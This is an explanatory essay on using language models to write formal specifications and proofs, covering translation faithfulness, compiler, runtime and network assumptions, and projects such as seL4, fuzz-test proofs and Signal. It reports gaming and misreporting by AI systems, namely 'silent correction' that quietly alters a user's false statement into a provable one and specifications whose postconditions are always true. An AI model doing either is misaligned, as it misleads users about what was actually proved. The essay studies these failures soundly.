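Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade translations of 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that Lean had accepted as well-formed. Two other language models, which reviewed the 54 more closely with access to Lean's results, classified only four as real errors. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 had given different grades to two translations that Lean could prove equivalent. A reviewer's objection is therefore much more useful when it comes with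 an example of what the specification wrongly allows or forbids.

### How well language models write specifications

The best direct evidence of how well language models write program specifications comes from tests on programming problems. In Verus-SpecGym, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every example for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex did so for 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%, and three open-weight models for between 21.5% and 25.5%. On a similar task in VeriContest, GPT-5.5 succeeded 57.16% of the time. Newer models have since appeared, so these figures probably understate what language models can do now.

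The faulty specifications in Verus-SpecGym failed in three main ways. Some left out assumptions about the input that a proof of a correct program might need. Others accepted incorrect outputs, such as pairs of numbers with a common factor when the problem asked for pairs without one. Still others rejected correct outputs, in one case because the formula was needlessly complicated.

Writing a specification was harder for GPT-5.3 Codex than writing a program. Of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification and each input had only one right output, the model solved 153 in Python. It could usually write a program to compute the answer even though it had failed to describe that answer correctly in a formula.

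Developers can end up with worse specifications if they choose a system by how often its files pass the verifier. Wang and colleagues compared two systems, AutoVerus and StarVerus, that used the older model GPT-4o to write a program's specification and proof. The verifier, Verus, accepted 77.0% of the files from AutoVerus and 73.4% of those from StarVerus. But 12.6% of the AutoVerus specifications had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus.

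Studies of mathematics show a similar gap between statements that a proof assistant accepts and statements that mean the right thing. They concern theorems, not programs, but turning English into a formula is a closely related task. Zhang and colleagues built an agent from GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of the agent's translations as well-formed, but two language-model judges considered only 57.7% faithful to the original. Human reviewers confirmed most of the judges' rejections, so at least 23.8% of all the statements had a well-formed but wrong translation.

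Error messages contributed to this gap. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed translations, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could read Lean's error messages and try again, it produced 203, and the judges accepted 127. The feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but well-formed translations that the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. Error messages help a model write a translation that Lean accepts, even if the changes alter its meaning.

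The newer models did much better without any tools. Lean accepted 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's, and GPT-5.2 judged that each model had translated 83.3% of the statements faithfully. Many of GPT-5.2's rejections were mistaken, so the true rates may be higher. But nobody reviewed the translations it accepted, and the models may have seen these public textbooks in training. The results therefore don't show how well the models would specify an unfamiliar program.

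Most tests of translation use only true statements, so they can't show what happens when the person asking has made a mistake. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested this by altering correct steps from mathematical arguments to make them false. They had eight systems translate both versions into Lean and tried to prove or refute the translations. If they could prove the translation of a false step, the system had changed the step's meaning.

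The false step about 3^x = 5 that Tolmach and Klaus quote comes from this study. Kimina, the system that translated it, made x a real number when the step was correct and switched to natural numbers only for the false version.

Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. All four systems trained specifically for translation did it often, and those that were better at translating correct steps did it more, possibly because they learned mainly from true statements and so tend to produce statements that Lean can prove. Four general-purpose language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less often.

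The test detects only some unfaithful translations. A system could pass by translating every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1, which preserves only whether the step is true. The test also misses cases where the prover finds neither a proof nor a refutation, so the real error rates could be higher than measured.

Silent correction would be a problem for program specifications too. If a customer asks for a discount rule that contradicts itself, a language model should point out the contradiction. If it quietly changes one of the conditions instead, a program can meet the new specification, and the customer may never learn that the original request was impossible.

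## Matching the proof to the program that runs

A program can fail even if its specification says exactly what people want and every kernel accepts the proof. The proof is about a mathematical model of the program, and the computer runs something else. To rely on the program, people need this argument:

```
proved:     for every allowed x, model(x) meets the specification
assumed:    for every allowed x, running the program on x gives model(x)
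therefore:  for every allowed x, running the program on x meets the specification
```

A proof that binary search is correct with unlimited integers does not guarantee that it is correct on a computer whose integers are limited. Whether a proof applies to the running program also depends on the translation of the source code into logic, the compiler, the runtime library, the operating system, the hardware, and the behavior of networks and users.

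### Translating source code into logic

A program written in Lean can be the subject of a Lean proof directly, because Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. For a program in TypeScript or C, somebody has to produce a version that the proof can refer to. Tolmach and Klaus compare two ways of doing this. A translator can apply fixed rules, based on a definition of what each construct in the language means. Alternatively, a language model can read the code and write its own version in Lean. This version is only an interpretation, and it may leave out an error case or misjudge how parts of the program call each other. For example:

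```
withdraw(amount):
    if balance ≥ amount then
        pay(amount)
        balance := balance − amount
```

Suppose `pay` also runs code that the customer supplied, perhaps to record the payment. If the translation treats `pay` as a single step that doesn't affect the balance, proving that the balance never falls below zero is easy. But in the real program, the customer's code can call `withdraw` again before the balance changes. With a balance of 100, two withdrawals of 100 both pass the check, and the balance ends at −100.

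Translators with fixed rules contain mistakes too, but correcting one rule corrects the translation of every program it applies to. One can also prove such a translator correct by showing that it preserves the meaning of each construct, then extending this to whole programs by induction.

An easier check is to run the model and the original program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This exposes common mistakes but can miss rare ones. If the two differ on one input in a billion, a million random inputs have a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference.

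Anthropic used a similar comparison for FlashProve, a research prototype it published in November 2026. FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and the developers do not promise that all three agree. Someone has to check the Lean statements by hand.

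FlashProve includes two programs that check its cryptographic proofs. The slower one is written in Lean, and the developers proved that it accepts only statements covered by their soundness theorem. The faster one is written in C++ for everyday use and has no such guarantee, but it agreed with the Lean version on every test proof. An attacker would look for a forged proof that only the C++ version accepts, and the tests may not have included anything like it. Users with a lot at stake could therefore run the Lean version before making a final decision.

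The software that generates the cryptographic proofs has not been formally verified. A mistake in it can't make a sound checker accept a false claim, but it could reveal something about the language model's secret weights, the numbers that determine its replies. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the time it takes to generate a proof might also leak information about the weights, a risk the developers did not address in this version. It also reports that the proof covers a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic and no random choices, so a reply produced with the usual floating-point arithmetic or random sampling could differ from the one the proof covers.

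### Linking a design to its code

Complete systems often have too much detail for one proof, so engineers verify a simpler model of the design. Many use TLA+, a language that describes a system by its variables, their starting values and the actions that can change them. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, give the example of a lock in the operating system Asterinas. Programs can have several threads, which run at the same time, and the lock stops them from using the same data at once. In simplified form, the design has two actions:

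```
acquire:  if the lock is free, the thread takes it
release:  if the thread holds the lock, it becomes free
```

It is easy to prove that the design lets at most one thread hold this lock. Extending that result to the code requires a *refinement proof*, which matches every step of the code with either an action of the design or no change in the design's state. In Asterinas, a waiting thread repeatedly runs an instruction that checks whether the lock is free and, if so, takes it in the same step. A failed attempt leaves the design's state unchanged, and a successful one matches the action "acquire". If the code checked the lock in one step and took it in the next, two threads could both find it free and then take it. The refinement proof would fail because the design has no action for taking a lock that another thread holds.

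A verified design is weak evidence that the code is correct unless a refinement proof connects the two. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* makes this point about Raft, a protocol that lets several servers agree on the order of operations even if some crash. The company, which sells testing software, argues that starting from a formal specification prevents a great many bugs. But the finished code is only as reliable as the assumptions of the people or language models that write it.

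A language model can widen the gap by describing the design from memory instead of describing the code. *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, a SIGOPS article by the SysMoBench team, describes a request to Claude for a TLA+ model of etcd, a database that uses Raft. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little specific to etcd.

SysMoBench measures this problem on 11 real systems. The benchmark checks whether a TLA+ model has valid syntax, runs, conforms to the system's code, and satisfies the required safety and liveness properties. To check conformance, the researchers add logging to the real system and split the resulting record into single steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A model checker then checks whether the TLA+ model allows each step.

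In results from May 2026, leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on the required properties. They did well on simple locks and much worse on distributed systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored only 25% overall on two of the distributed systems. A model by Claude Sonnet of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, contained two typical mistakes in the election of a leader:

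| Event | Real code | TLA+ model |
|---|---|---|
| a server changes its vote | replaces the old vote | keeps both votes |
| a message arrives from a later election round | moves to the later round, then handles the message | cannot handle the message |

Keeping both votes leads to states that the real system never enters, so a model checker could report faults that cannot happen. Refusing the message excludes states that occur in every real election, so a proof could succeed even if the code fails in those states. For safety properties, a model that allows too much is therefore better than one that allows too little. If the model allows everything the code does, a safety proof for the model also holds for the code, even if the model allows some impossible behavior.

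The May averages are for language models without an agent's tools. Coding agents that can explore the whole code base do much better. Specula, an agent from the same team, got full scores for conformance and the required properties on all the current tasks. *Specula* (2026) reports that earlier language models needed a lot of help to write good models of this kind, while recent ones can do much more of the work alone.

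Even a full score only shows that the model agrees with the recorded steps. In one run, the code for a certain lock operation never executed, so the record contained no example of it and the benchmark couldn't test that part of the model. Recording more varied runs reduces this risk. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) notes that the database company MongoDB has used this method to compare TLA+ models with recordings of its own software.

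### The compiler

A proof about source code can also fail to hold for the compiled program because the compiler translates the code wrongly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, looked for such mistakes with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. This works only if each program has a single correct output, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation for which the C standard defines no behavior and which compilers may handle differently.

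Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, one widely distributed version of GCC translated a comparison of two small numbers so that 1 counted as larger than 255, an error that a proof about the source code would not have prevented.

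One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. The wrong code that Yang and colleagues found in CompCert came from outside the proved parts. Six of the bugs were in the front end, which reads the source code and prepares it for the verified steps. One affected this expression:

```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and should give 1. CompCert's code gave 0, which is the result if the processor reads −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295.

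Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has a 16-bit field for the amount of memory to reserve, which can hold only numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The model did not include this limit, and CompCert produced the instruction with −44,432. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected the number, so no faulty program resulted. But the compiler's proof could not have exposed the mistake, because the instruction was valid in the model.

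Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert without finding wrong code from its verified optimisations, although they found bugs in the corresponding part of every other compiler they tested. This is strong evidence that the proof made a difference, but it doesn't cover programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, which Csmith, their test generator, could not produce. Partly in response to the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end.

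### Proof on source code or on the binary

Another way to avoid trusting the compiler is to prove properties of its output, as in the 2026 proofs about Signal and open-source libraries. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that such proofs have the further advantage of needing a model of the machine's instructions instead of the source language, and that the machine model is probably simpler. Keles adds that the same machine model can be used for programs written in many languages.

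Here is what each approach relies on, besides the specification and the proof checker:

| Approach | Must be right | Needs a new proof after a change to |
|---|---|---|
| Proof on source code, ordinary compiler | model of the language, compiler, libraries, system, hardware | the source code |
| Proof on source code, verified compiler | unproved parts of the compiler, libraries, system, model of the machine | the source code |
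| Proof on the binary | model of the machine, system, any code left out of the proof | the source code, compiler, settings or type of processor |

If the program's proof and the compiler's proof use the same model of the source language, a verified compiler can also remove the need to trust that model. An error in the model affects both proofs in the same way, so together they still establish a correct statement about the machine code. If the proofs use different models, a mismatch between them can go unnoticed.

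The main disadvantage of binary proofs is that the specification can be harder to read. In source code, a sorting program takes a list and returns a list. In the binary, the specification has to describe where in memory the list starts, how many bytes each element uses, where the result goes and which other memory the program must not change. These details make it easier to overlook a missing requirement.

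Proofs on source code suit programs that change often or run on many kinds of machine. Proofs on binaries are best for small, stable components that attackers are likely to target, where a compiler bug could open a security hole. Language models make the extra length of a binary proof less of an obstacle, but people still have to understand its specification.

Both approaches assume that the hardware works correctly. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. It calculated 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. A proof about the binary would have missed this error because it would have assumed that the division instruction worked as documented. Engineers can reduce the risk by running the same instructions on the chip and on the model and comparing the results, and chip designers can verify the circuits themselves.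 Neither method prevents physical faults, such as a memory cell changing its value, but error-correcting memory can repair many of them.

A model of the machine may also leave out time. If it does, even a proof about the binary can't rule out a password checker revealing the password through its running time.

### The runtime library

Most programs depend on a runtime library for basic services such as reserving memory and reading files. The compression library lean-zip shows how this dependence can undermine a verified program. AI agents wrote lean-zip in Lean and proved, among other things, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, as long as the data is smaller than a gigabyte. A later version, shown by Lean FRO, lets the caller choose the limit.

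*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library in April 2026. A researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing the code would not learn it had been verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, completing 105.8 million runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs outside it.

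One was the crash mentioned earlier, caused by a tiny ZIP file whose contents are listed as several exabytes. The standard program `unzip` avoids the problem by comparing the listed size with the file's actual size before reserving memory. Lean-zip could add the same check, and a specification could require it.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime library, which is written in C++. To store n bytes, the library reserves n + 24 bytes, but the sum has to fit into 64 bits:

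```
n:                 2^64 − 1
n + 24:            2^64 + 23
stored in 64 bits: 23
```

The library therefore reserved only 23 bytes, then tried to read up to n bytes of the file into them. Any bytes that did not fit overwrote neighbouring memory, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 released until then.

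More theorems about lean-zip would not have exposed this bug, because Lean proofs depend on the assumption that the runtime library handles arrays correctly. Developers can reduce the risk by testing the library heavily, keeping it small or verifying it separately. The compression proof is still valid, since the library is separate from the kernel that checked it, but the bug endangers anyone whose computer opens a malicious file.

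### The operating system, the network and the users

Programs that communicate and store data also depend on what their proofs assume about the outside world. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16. Eleven were in or around the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified program to the operating system. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. The shim-layer bugs came from assumptions like these:

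| Assumption | What can happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a request arrives in one piece | the network delivers part of it first | the server crashes |
| a client's text contains no line breaks | a client includes one | the server runs part of the text as a separate command |
| every entry in the log on disk is complete | a crash interrupts the writing of an entry | the server crashes whenever it tries to restart |
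| a file that won't open doesn't exist | the operating system has a temporary error | the server ignores saved data |
| there is always enough stack memory | another server falls more than 500,000 requests behind | the server crashes |

Some of these bugs broke the very property that the developers had proved. Chapar was supposed to guarantee causal consistency, so that nobody sees an answer without the question that prompted it. Its proof assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged messages by a method that can deliver the same message twice. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cem use different servers:

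```
Ann writes:     question = "none"
Ann writes:     question = "When do we meet?"
Bob reads the question and writes:  answer = "At noon"
Cem's server receives Ann's first message again
Cem reads:      answer = "At noon", then question = "none"
```

The repeated message restores the old value on Cem's server, so Cem sees the answer without the question. When a message was lost, Chapar never sent it again, so some clients never saw the update.

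The stack memory bug is unusual because the function that crashed came from Verdi's verified code. The function calls itself once for each missing request, and each call uses stack memory. Its result was correct in the model, which had no limit on this memory. Fixing the bug would have required a proof about memory use or a function whose stack use doesn't grow with the number of missing requests.

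One of the specification bugs shows how an assumption can go unnoticed even when the program is right. IronFleet's code ensures that a repeated request takes effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this, and the program still passed verification. The developers confirmed that the specification didn't require this guarantee, but said they already knew that and didn't consider it part of the property they wanted to prove. They added a comment to warn users.

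Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the three systems' protocol implementations, although they looked specifically for them. Mature unverified distributed systems had many such bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but together with the results for CompCert and lean-zip, they suggest that proofs work well where people apply them and that testing should concentrate on the boundaries.

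The boundaries can be small enough to test thoroughly. In the three systems, each interface component typically had only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that repeats and reorders network messages, interrupts disk writes and returns false errors from the operating system. It also makes small changes to a program and checks whether the changed version still meets the specification. The toolkit can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

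Developers can also extend the proof to cover more of the running program. Five of the 11 shim-layer bugs involved communication, and verified communication code could have prevented them. IronFleet's developers had proved that every message fits into a network packet, whereas Verdi's servers produced messages that were too large. Of the three systems, IronFleet had the fewest unverified components, and it was the only one without a shim-layer bug.

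## Specifying large systems

Specification C for sorting takes one line. A hospital's records system has thousands of rules, and some of them exist only in the heads of the people who work there. Writing them all down would take a long time, but the main obstacles in a large system are that the rules affect one another and that some of what people want has no agreed formula.

### Why complete specifications get harder

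Two features can each be clear and still conflict when people use them together. Take two telephone services:

```
blocking:    if Ann blocks Bob, Bob's calls never ring Ann's phone
forwarding:  if Cem forwards calls to Ann, every call to Cem rings Ann's phone
```

Suppose Ann blocks calls from Bob, Cem forwards calls to Ann, and Bob calls Cem. The blocking rule requires Ann's phone to stay silent and the forwarding rule requires it to ring, so no program can meet both. Somebody has to decide which rule takes priority. Ten features have 45 pairs that could conflict, but 1,000 features have 499,500, and some conflicts involve three or more features.

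Real software has many such combinations. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic had Claude examine 25 open-source projects with more than five million lines of code. Claude listed over 17,000 configuration options, an average of about 680 per project, or some 230,000 pairs in a typical project. It found 162 combinations that the software accepted although the documentation didn't explain how they should behave. In one, a setting required clients to prove their identity with a certificate, but a second setting that should only have delayed this check cancelled it. Nobody noticed for more than 20 years. Separate specifications of the two settings could both have been correct without covering what should happen when they were used together.

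Requirements can also conflict because people want different things:

```
privacy:    only a patient's own doctors can open the patient's record
emergency:  any doctor on duty can open an unconscious patient's record
```

A solver can find the conflict by looking for a situation that the two rules treat differently, such as an unconscious patient and a duty doctor who has never treated them, but the hospital has to decide how to resolve it. The hospital might allow access in emergencies and inform the patient afterwards, which adds a requirement about messages to patients. If the law on medical records later changes, the developers have to revise the rules and recheck every proof that relied on them.

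Much of a large system's environment is outside its developers' control. A messaging service can't promise that every message will arrive, because the recipient may never switch on their phone again. It can promise delivery if both phones are online for long enough, but every such condition narrows the guarantee, and people will do things that none of the conditions cover. In *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article on companies that want to verify the world's software, Metz points out that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use an application.

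Nobody knows how to specify some qualities of software. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a precise job and a simple interface, and a user interface to the seat, which depends on taste and on who is sitting in it. Some parts of a user interface can be specified, such as the minimum contrast between text and background or the minimum size of buttons. But a page could satisfy both rules and still put "delete everything" right next to "save", and the rules would not stop an automated search from choosing this layout.

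### Proving a few critical properties

Developers of large systems can choose the few properties whose failure would do the most damage, prove those, and test the rest. Category Labs did this for the blockchain rule that any accepted transaction can pay its fees. The network accepts a transaction before running it, so money could leave the account in between. The design therefore makes accounts keep a reserve, which an exception lets an account spend only if it has no delegation allowing other code to act for it and hasn't recently asked to add or remove one.

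The fee rule can be stated in one sentence, without mentioning the reserve or the exception. The proof has to account for both, so it would fail if the exception were too permissive. In July 2025, proving the rule by hand for a model of the design took four person-weeks. Category Labs now thinks agents could do more than 95% of that work.

Memory safety is a popular specification for large programs because a new feature needs new proofs but no new requirement. *SafeJIT* (2026) reports a proof of memory safety for a just-in-time engine, which translates programs into machine code while they run, and for the code it generates, including optimised code. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the engine and the proof under the guidance of one researcher, and the first version took about ten working days. Claude agents then added features such as objects and automatic memory management, each in a separate copy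 of the project, and merged each feature only when the proof covered the whole engine again.

Memory errors account for 70% of all security vulnerabilities, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*. But a proof of memory safety would not have found the bug that left out a certificate check for 20 years, because no memory error was involved.

### Contracts between parts

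Even a single property is hard to prove for a million lines of code at once. Developers can divide the work by giving each part a contract, which consists of the part's precondition and postcondition. Here is a contract for the part of an online shop that sets goods aside for a customer:

```
reserve(n)
precondition:   n ≥ 1
postcondition:  either the result is "ok", stock = old stock − n and stock ≥ 0,
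                or the result is "sold out" and stock = old stock
```

Suppose the developers want to prove that the checkout never sells more than the shop has in stock. Wherever the checkout calls `reserve`, the verifier uses the contract for `reserve` instead of its code. A separate proof shows that the code meets the contract. The developers can later move the stock records to another database without redoing the checkout's proof, as long as the new version of `reserve` still meets the contract.

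Giving each function a contract keeps the number of proofs manageable. If a program calls 20 functions in turn and each can take two paths, there are about a million routes through the program, but with contracts it needs only 20 proofs about the functions and one about the code that calls them. Contracts also let several agents work at the same time. In the *SafeJIT* project, one agent wrote the specifications and assigned groups of functions to 22 other agents, about six of which worked at any one time. It then reviewed and merged their results.

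Contracts need more care when two parts depend on each other. Compare these two pairs of promises:

```
safety:    A sends no negative number unless B has already sent one
           B sends no negative number unless A has already sent one

liveness:  A replies once B has replied
           B replies once A has replied
```

The safety promises ensure that neither part ever sends a negative number, because neither can be the first to do so. But A and B can both keep their liveness promises while waiting for each other forever. To prove that a system makes progress, developers have to break this circular dependency, for example by requiring A to reply within a second whatever B does. This is harder in a system with hundreds of parts, because the circular dependency may pass through many of them and no single contract will look wrong.

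### Existing programs and tests as specifications

Old software rarely comes with contracts, but the program itself can serve as a specification. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) has agents look for a faster version of an existing program together with a proof that the two are equivalent. The agents produced verified versions that avoided building intermediate data structures or did calculations in a different order. Like superoptimisation, the method keeps the old program's mistakes, and it can't specify a feature that the old program lacks.

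People can also write one rule that produces a specification for each of many tasks. Theorem, a company that works on formal verification, calls such a rule a "task-level specification generator". Theorem's *lf-lean* uses one to translate Rocq files into Lean. People define once what makes a translation correct, and the software applies that definition to every file, so 1,000 translations need no more human specification work than ten. Theorem reports that this approach was 350 times as fast as manual verification. A mistake in the rule would affect every file, but people would have to correct it only once.

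Tests are the third source, and many projects already have them. A *fuzz test* is a small program that passes generated data to a library. Only a small change turns such a test into a general statement:

```
fuzzing:    for many generated inputs, run test(data) and report any crash
statement:  for every input under 64 MB, test(data) ends without a crash
```

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can test only a tiny share of them. A fuzz test already contains much of what a specification needs, such as the order in which a program should call the library's functions. Some tests also check results, such as whether compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original, and those checks become part of the specification too.

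### One kernel, 123 libraries and a messaging protocol

Three large verification projects illustrate these choices. The oldest concerns seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that manages memory and passes messages between programs. Its developers specified what every request to the kernel should do and proved in Isabelle that the C code does it. They could attempt a complete specification partly because a microkernel is kept small by leaving file systems and most device drivers to ordinary programs.

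Kleppmann calculates that the 20 person-years of work come to half a person-day for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly, and it did not cover the kernel's start-up code or its few hundred lines of assembly language.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries, using fuzz tests as specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for each of 239 tests, every input under 64 MB leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. They apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. The work took a few weeks. Smith's *Claude Writes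 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports 180 million lines, while Keles writes of a billion.

The attempted proofs exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") lists several, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Small inputs run faster, so fuzzers usually try those and were unlikely to find this bug. Claude repaired the bugs it found and proved the repaired versions, so some of the proofs don't apply to copies of the libraries that people had already installed. Claude found no proof for some other tests, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those tests so that others can try to prove them.

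The proofs don't establish that the libraries return correct results, except where a test checks them. They also don't cover functions that the tests never call, or x86 processors, which most personal computers use and whose instructions are harder to model. Work on x86 has begun. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program compiled for x86.

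Google DeepMind specified much more about a single piece of software. In November 2026, it announced that its AlphaProof Code system had verified core security properties of libsignal, the library behind the Signal messenger. Two of these properties show why they took more than a line to specify:

- *Forward secrecy*: an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security*: once an attacker has lost access and the two people have exchanged new keys, later messages are secret again.

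Each of these security properties needs an exact account of what the attacker can see, steal and change, and when. For example, post-compromise security offers no protection while the attacker still has access to the phone, as Libnanews' *Signal* points out.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a small command-line program, linked with libsignal, in which two people set up a conversation and exchange messages. The proofs leave out key generation, so the theorems would still hold if a fault made keys easy to guess. They also assume that the basic cryptographic operations satisfy their contracts. Most of the security analysis covers attackers with ordinary computers, but a separate proof in a simpler model shows that the first exchange of keys stays secret even from an attacker with a future quantum computer.

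About 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the security specifications and the model of the processor. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, announced the result with the lower figure of "over three million lines". The length of the trusted part matters more than the length of the proof to anyone checking what the proof means. The trusted part is three times as long as the C code of seL4, and reading it at 100 lines an hour would take 260 hours. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification. The agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to look at again.

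The team tested the specifications by putting two old bugs back into separate copies of the program. AlphaProof Code then proved that each copy violated a security theorem. These proofs are stronger evidence than failed attempts to prove the copies secure, because such attempts can also fail on correct programs. They show that the specifications rule out these two bugs, but not necessarily others.

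| | seL4 | 123 libraries | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | what every request to the kernel does | no crash, memory error or failed check in 239 tests | secrecy and authenticity of messages between two people |
| Proof applies to | C code | RISC-V binaries | Arm binary |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 180 million | 6.5 million |
| Reported effort | 20 person-years | a few weeks | four weeks |
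| Outside the proof | compiler, start-up code, assembly code, hardware | most results, other functions, programs with several threads | key generation, basic cryptographic operations, the app and the phone |

The efforts in the table are hard to compare. The seL4 figure is the total working time of everyone involved, while the other two are in calendar weeks and exclude the number of people and the computing costs. Google did not disclose what the Signal project cost, and earlier verification work by Signal's own developers sped it up, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. Lines of proof don't measure assurance either. The libraries have 900 times as many as seL4, but seL4's proof establishes what the kernel does, while most of the library proofs establish only that something bad doesn't happen.

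The two newer projects are still strong evidence that proof writing is no longer the main obstacle. Both produced proofs in a few weeks that would have taken experts years. Both also kept the specification work small, Anthropic and Theorem by reusing tests that others had written, and Google DeepMind by choosing a protocol that cryptographers had been defining precisely for a decade.

### Everyday programming tasks

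Most programming consists of small changes to large existing programs, and the person asking for a change usually describes it in a few sentences. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether formal specifications help with such work. It added a formal specification and a proved solution to each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems that users reported in Python projects.

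One task concerns Matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs. It cut off parts of some histograms because it worked out the limits of the picture from a simplified set of points. The specification of the repaired code has two main conditions:

```
every point lies inside the box
each of the four sides of the box touches at least one point
```

Without the second condition, a program could pass by drawing an enormous box around a tiny histogram.

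The new code calls an older function that supplies the points. Proving that function and everything it calls correct would have taken far too long, so the specification includes a contract stating that, with simplification switched off, the function returns exactly the original points in order. This contract is tested but not proved. Software runs the function on many inputs and discards the contract if any result violates it, and a verifier checks that the contract is strong enough for the proof to succeed. A contract that states less than the function does is harmless if the proof still works, but one that states more could let a faulty repair pass.

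Ma and colleagues also tested each specification with methods like those for smaller programs. The original faulty code had to fail verification, and most versions of the repaired code with a small deliberate change had to fail too. The link between the proof and the real program is weaker, because the proof is about a version of the code in a language the verifier supports. The researchers compared the two versions on at least 100,000 inputs. For two of their three verification tools, an agent had to translate the proved version back into Python for this comparison, which they consider the weakest part of the guarantee.

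They then gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8:

- About a quarter of its repairs that passed all the hidden tests were still wrong on some input. A structured description in English did not solve this.
- When the model received a correct formal specification, the share of tasks it solved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%, so two thirds of the failures disappeared.
- When the model had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed the researchers' review.

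Most of the rejected specifications covered part of the required behavior and left the rest open. The review rejected 92% of the specifications from tasks where the repair failed and 51% of those from tasks where it succeeded. These rates imply that fewer than half of the specifications passed, so they must come from a different count than the 56%, but the difference between failed and successful repairs is large.

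The improvement to 95.1% is probably more than a programmer could expect in practice, because the agent that prepared the correct specifications could see the official repair and the hidden tests. Other checks made sure that the specifications didn't give the repair away, but a programmer with a new problem has no official repair. Newer models may write better specifications than Claude Opus 4.8 did, but they will also be used on larger tasks. In SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, the average repair changes 146 lines in nine functions, compared with 14 lines in two functions here.

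### What cheap proofs change

Specialists agree that proofs have become much cheaper but disagree about the consequences. Kleppmann argues that for most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users suffer from the bugs while developers pay for the proofs. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people know how to write proofs like seL4's. If language models write the proofs, verification becomes worthwhile for far more software, and developers could stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read compiled machine code. The main remaining task would then be specification. Kleppmann thinks AI agents could help with this too by translating between formulas and English, and that the risk of losing details in translation is manageable.

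In an essay from Imperial College London, Benjamin Livshits is less optimistic about specifying large systems. Livshits uses the term "specification inversion" for cases where the complete specification of a messy application is harder to write than the application itself. People who program by hand work out a specification in their heads as they go. If a machine writes the program, somebody has to do this thinking separately and get every detail right. Livshits recommends verifying well-defined cores, using types and property-based tests for much of the rest, and paying close attention to the boundaries between the two parts.

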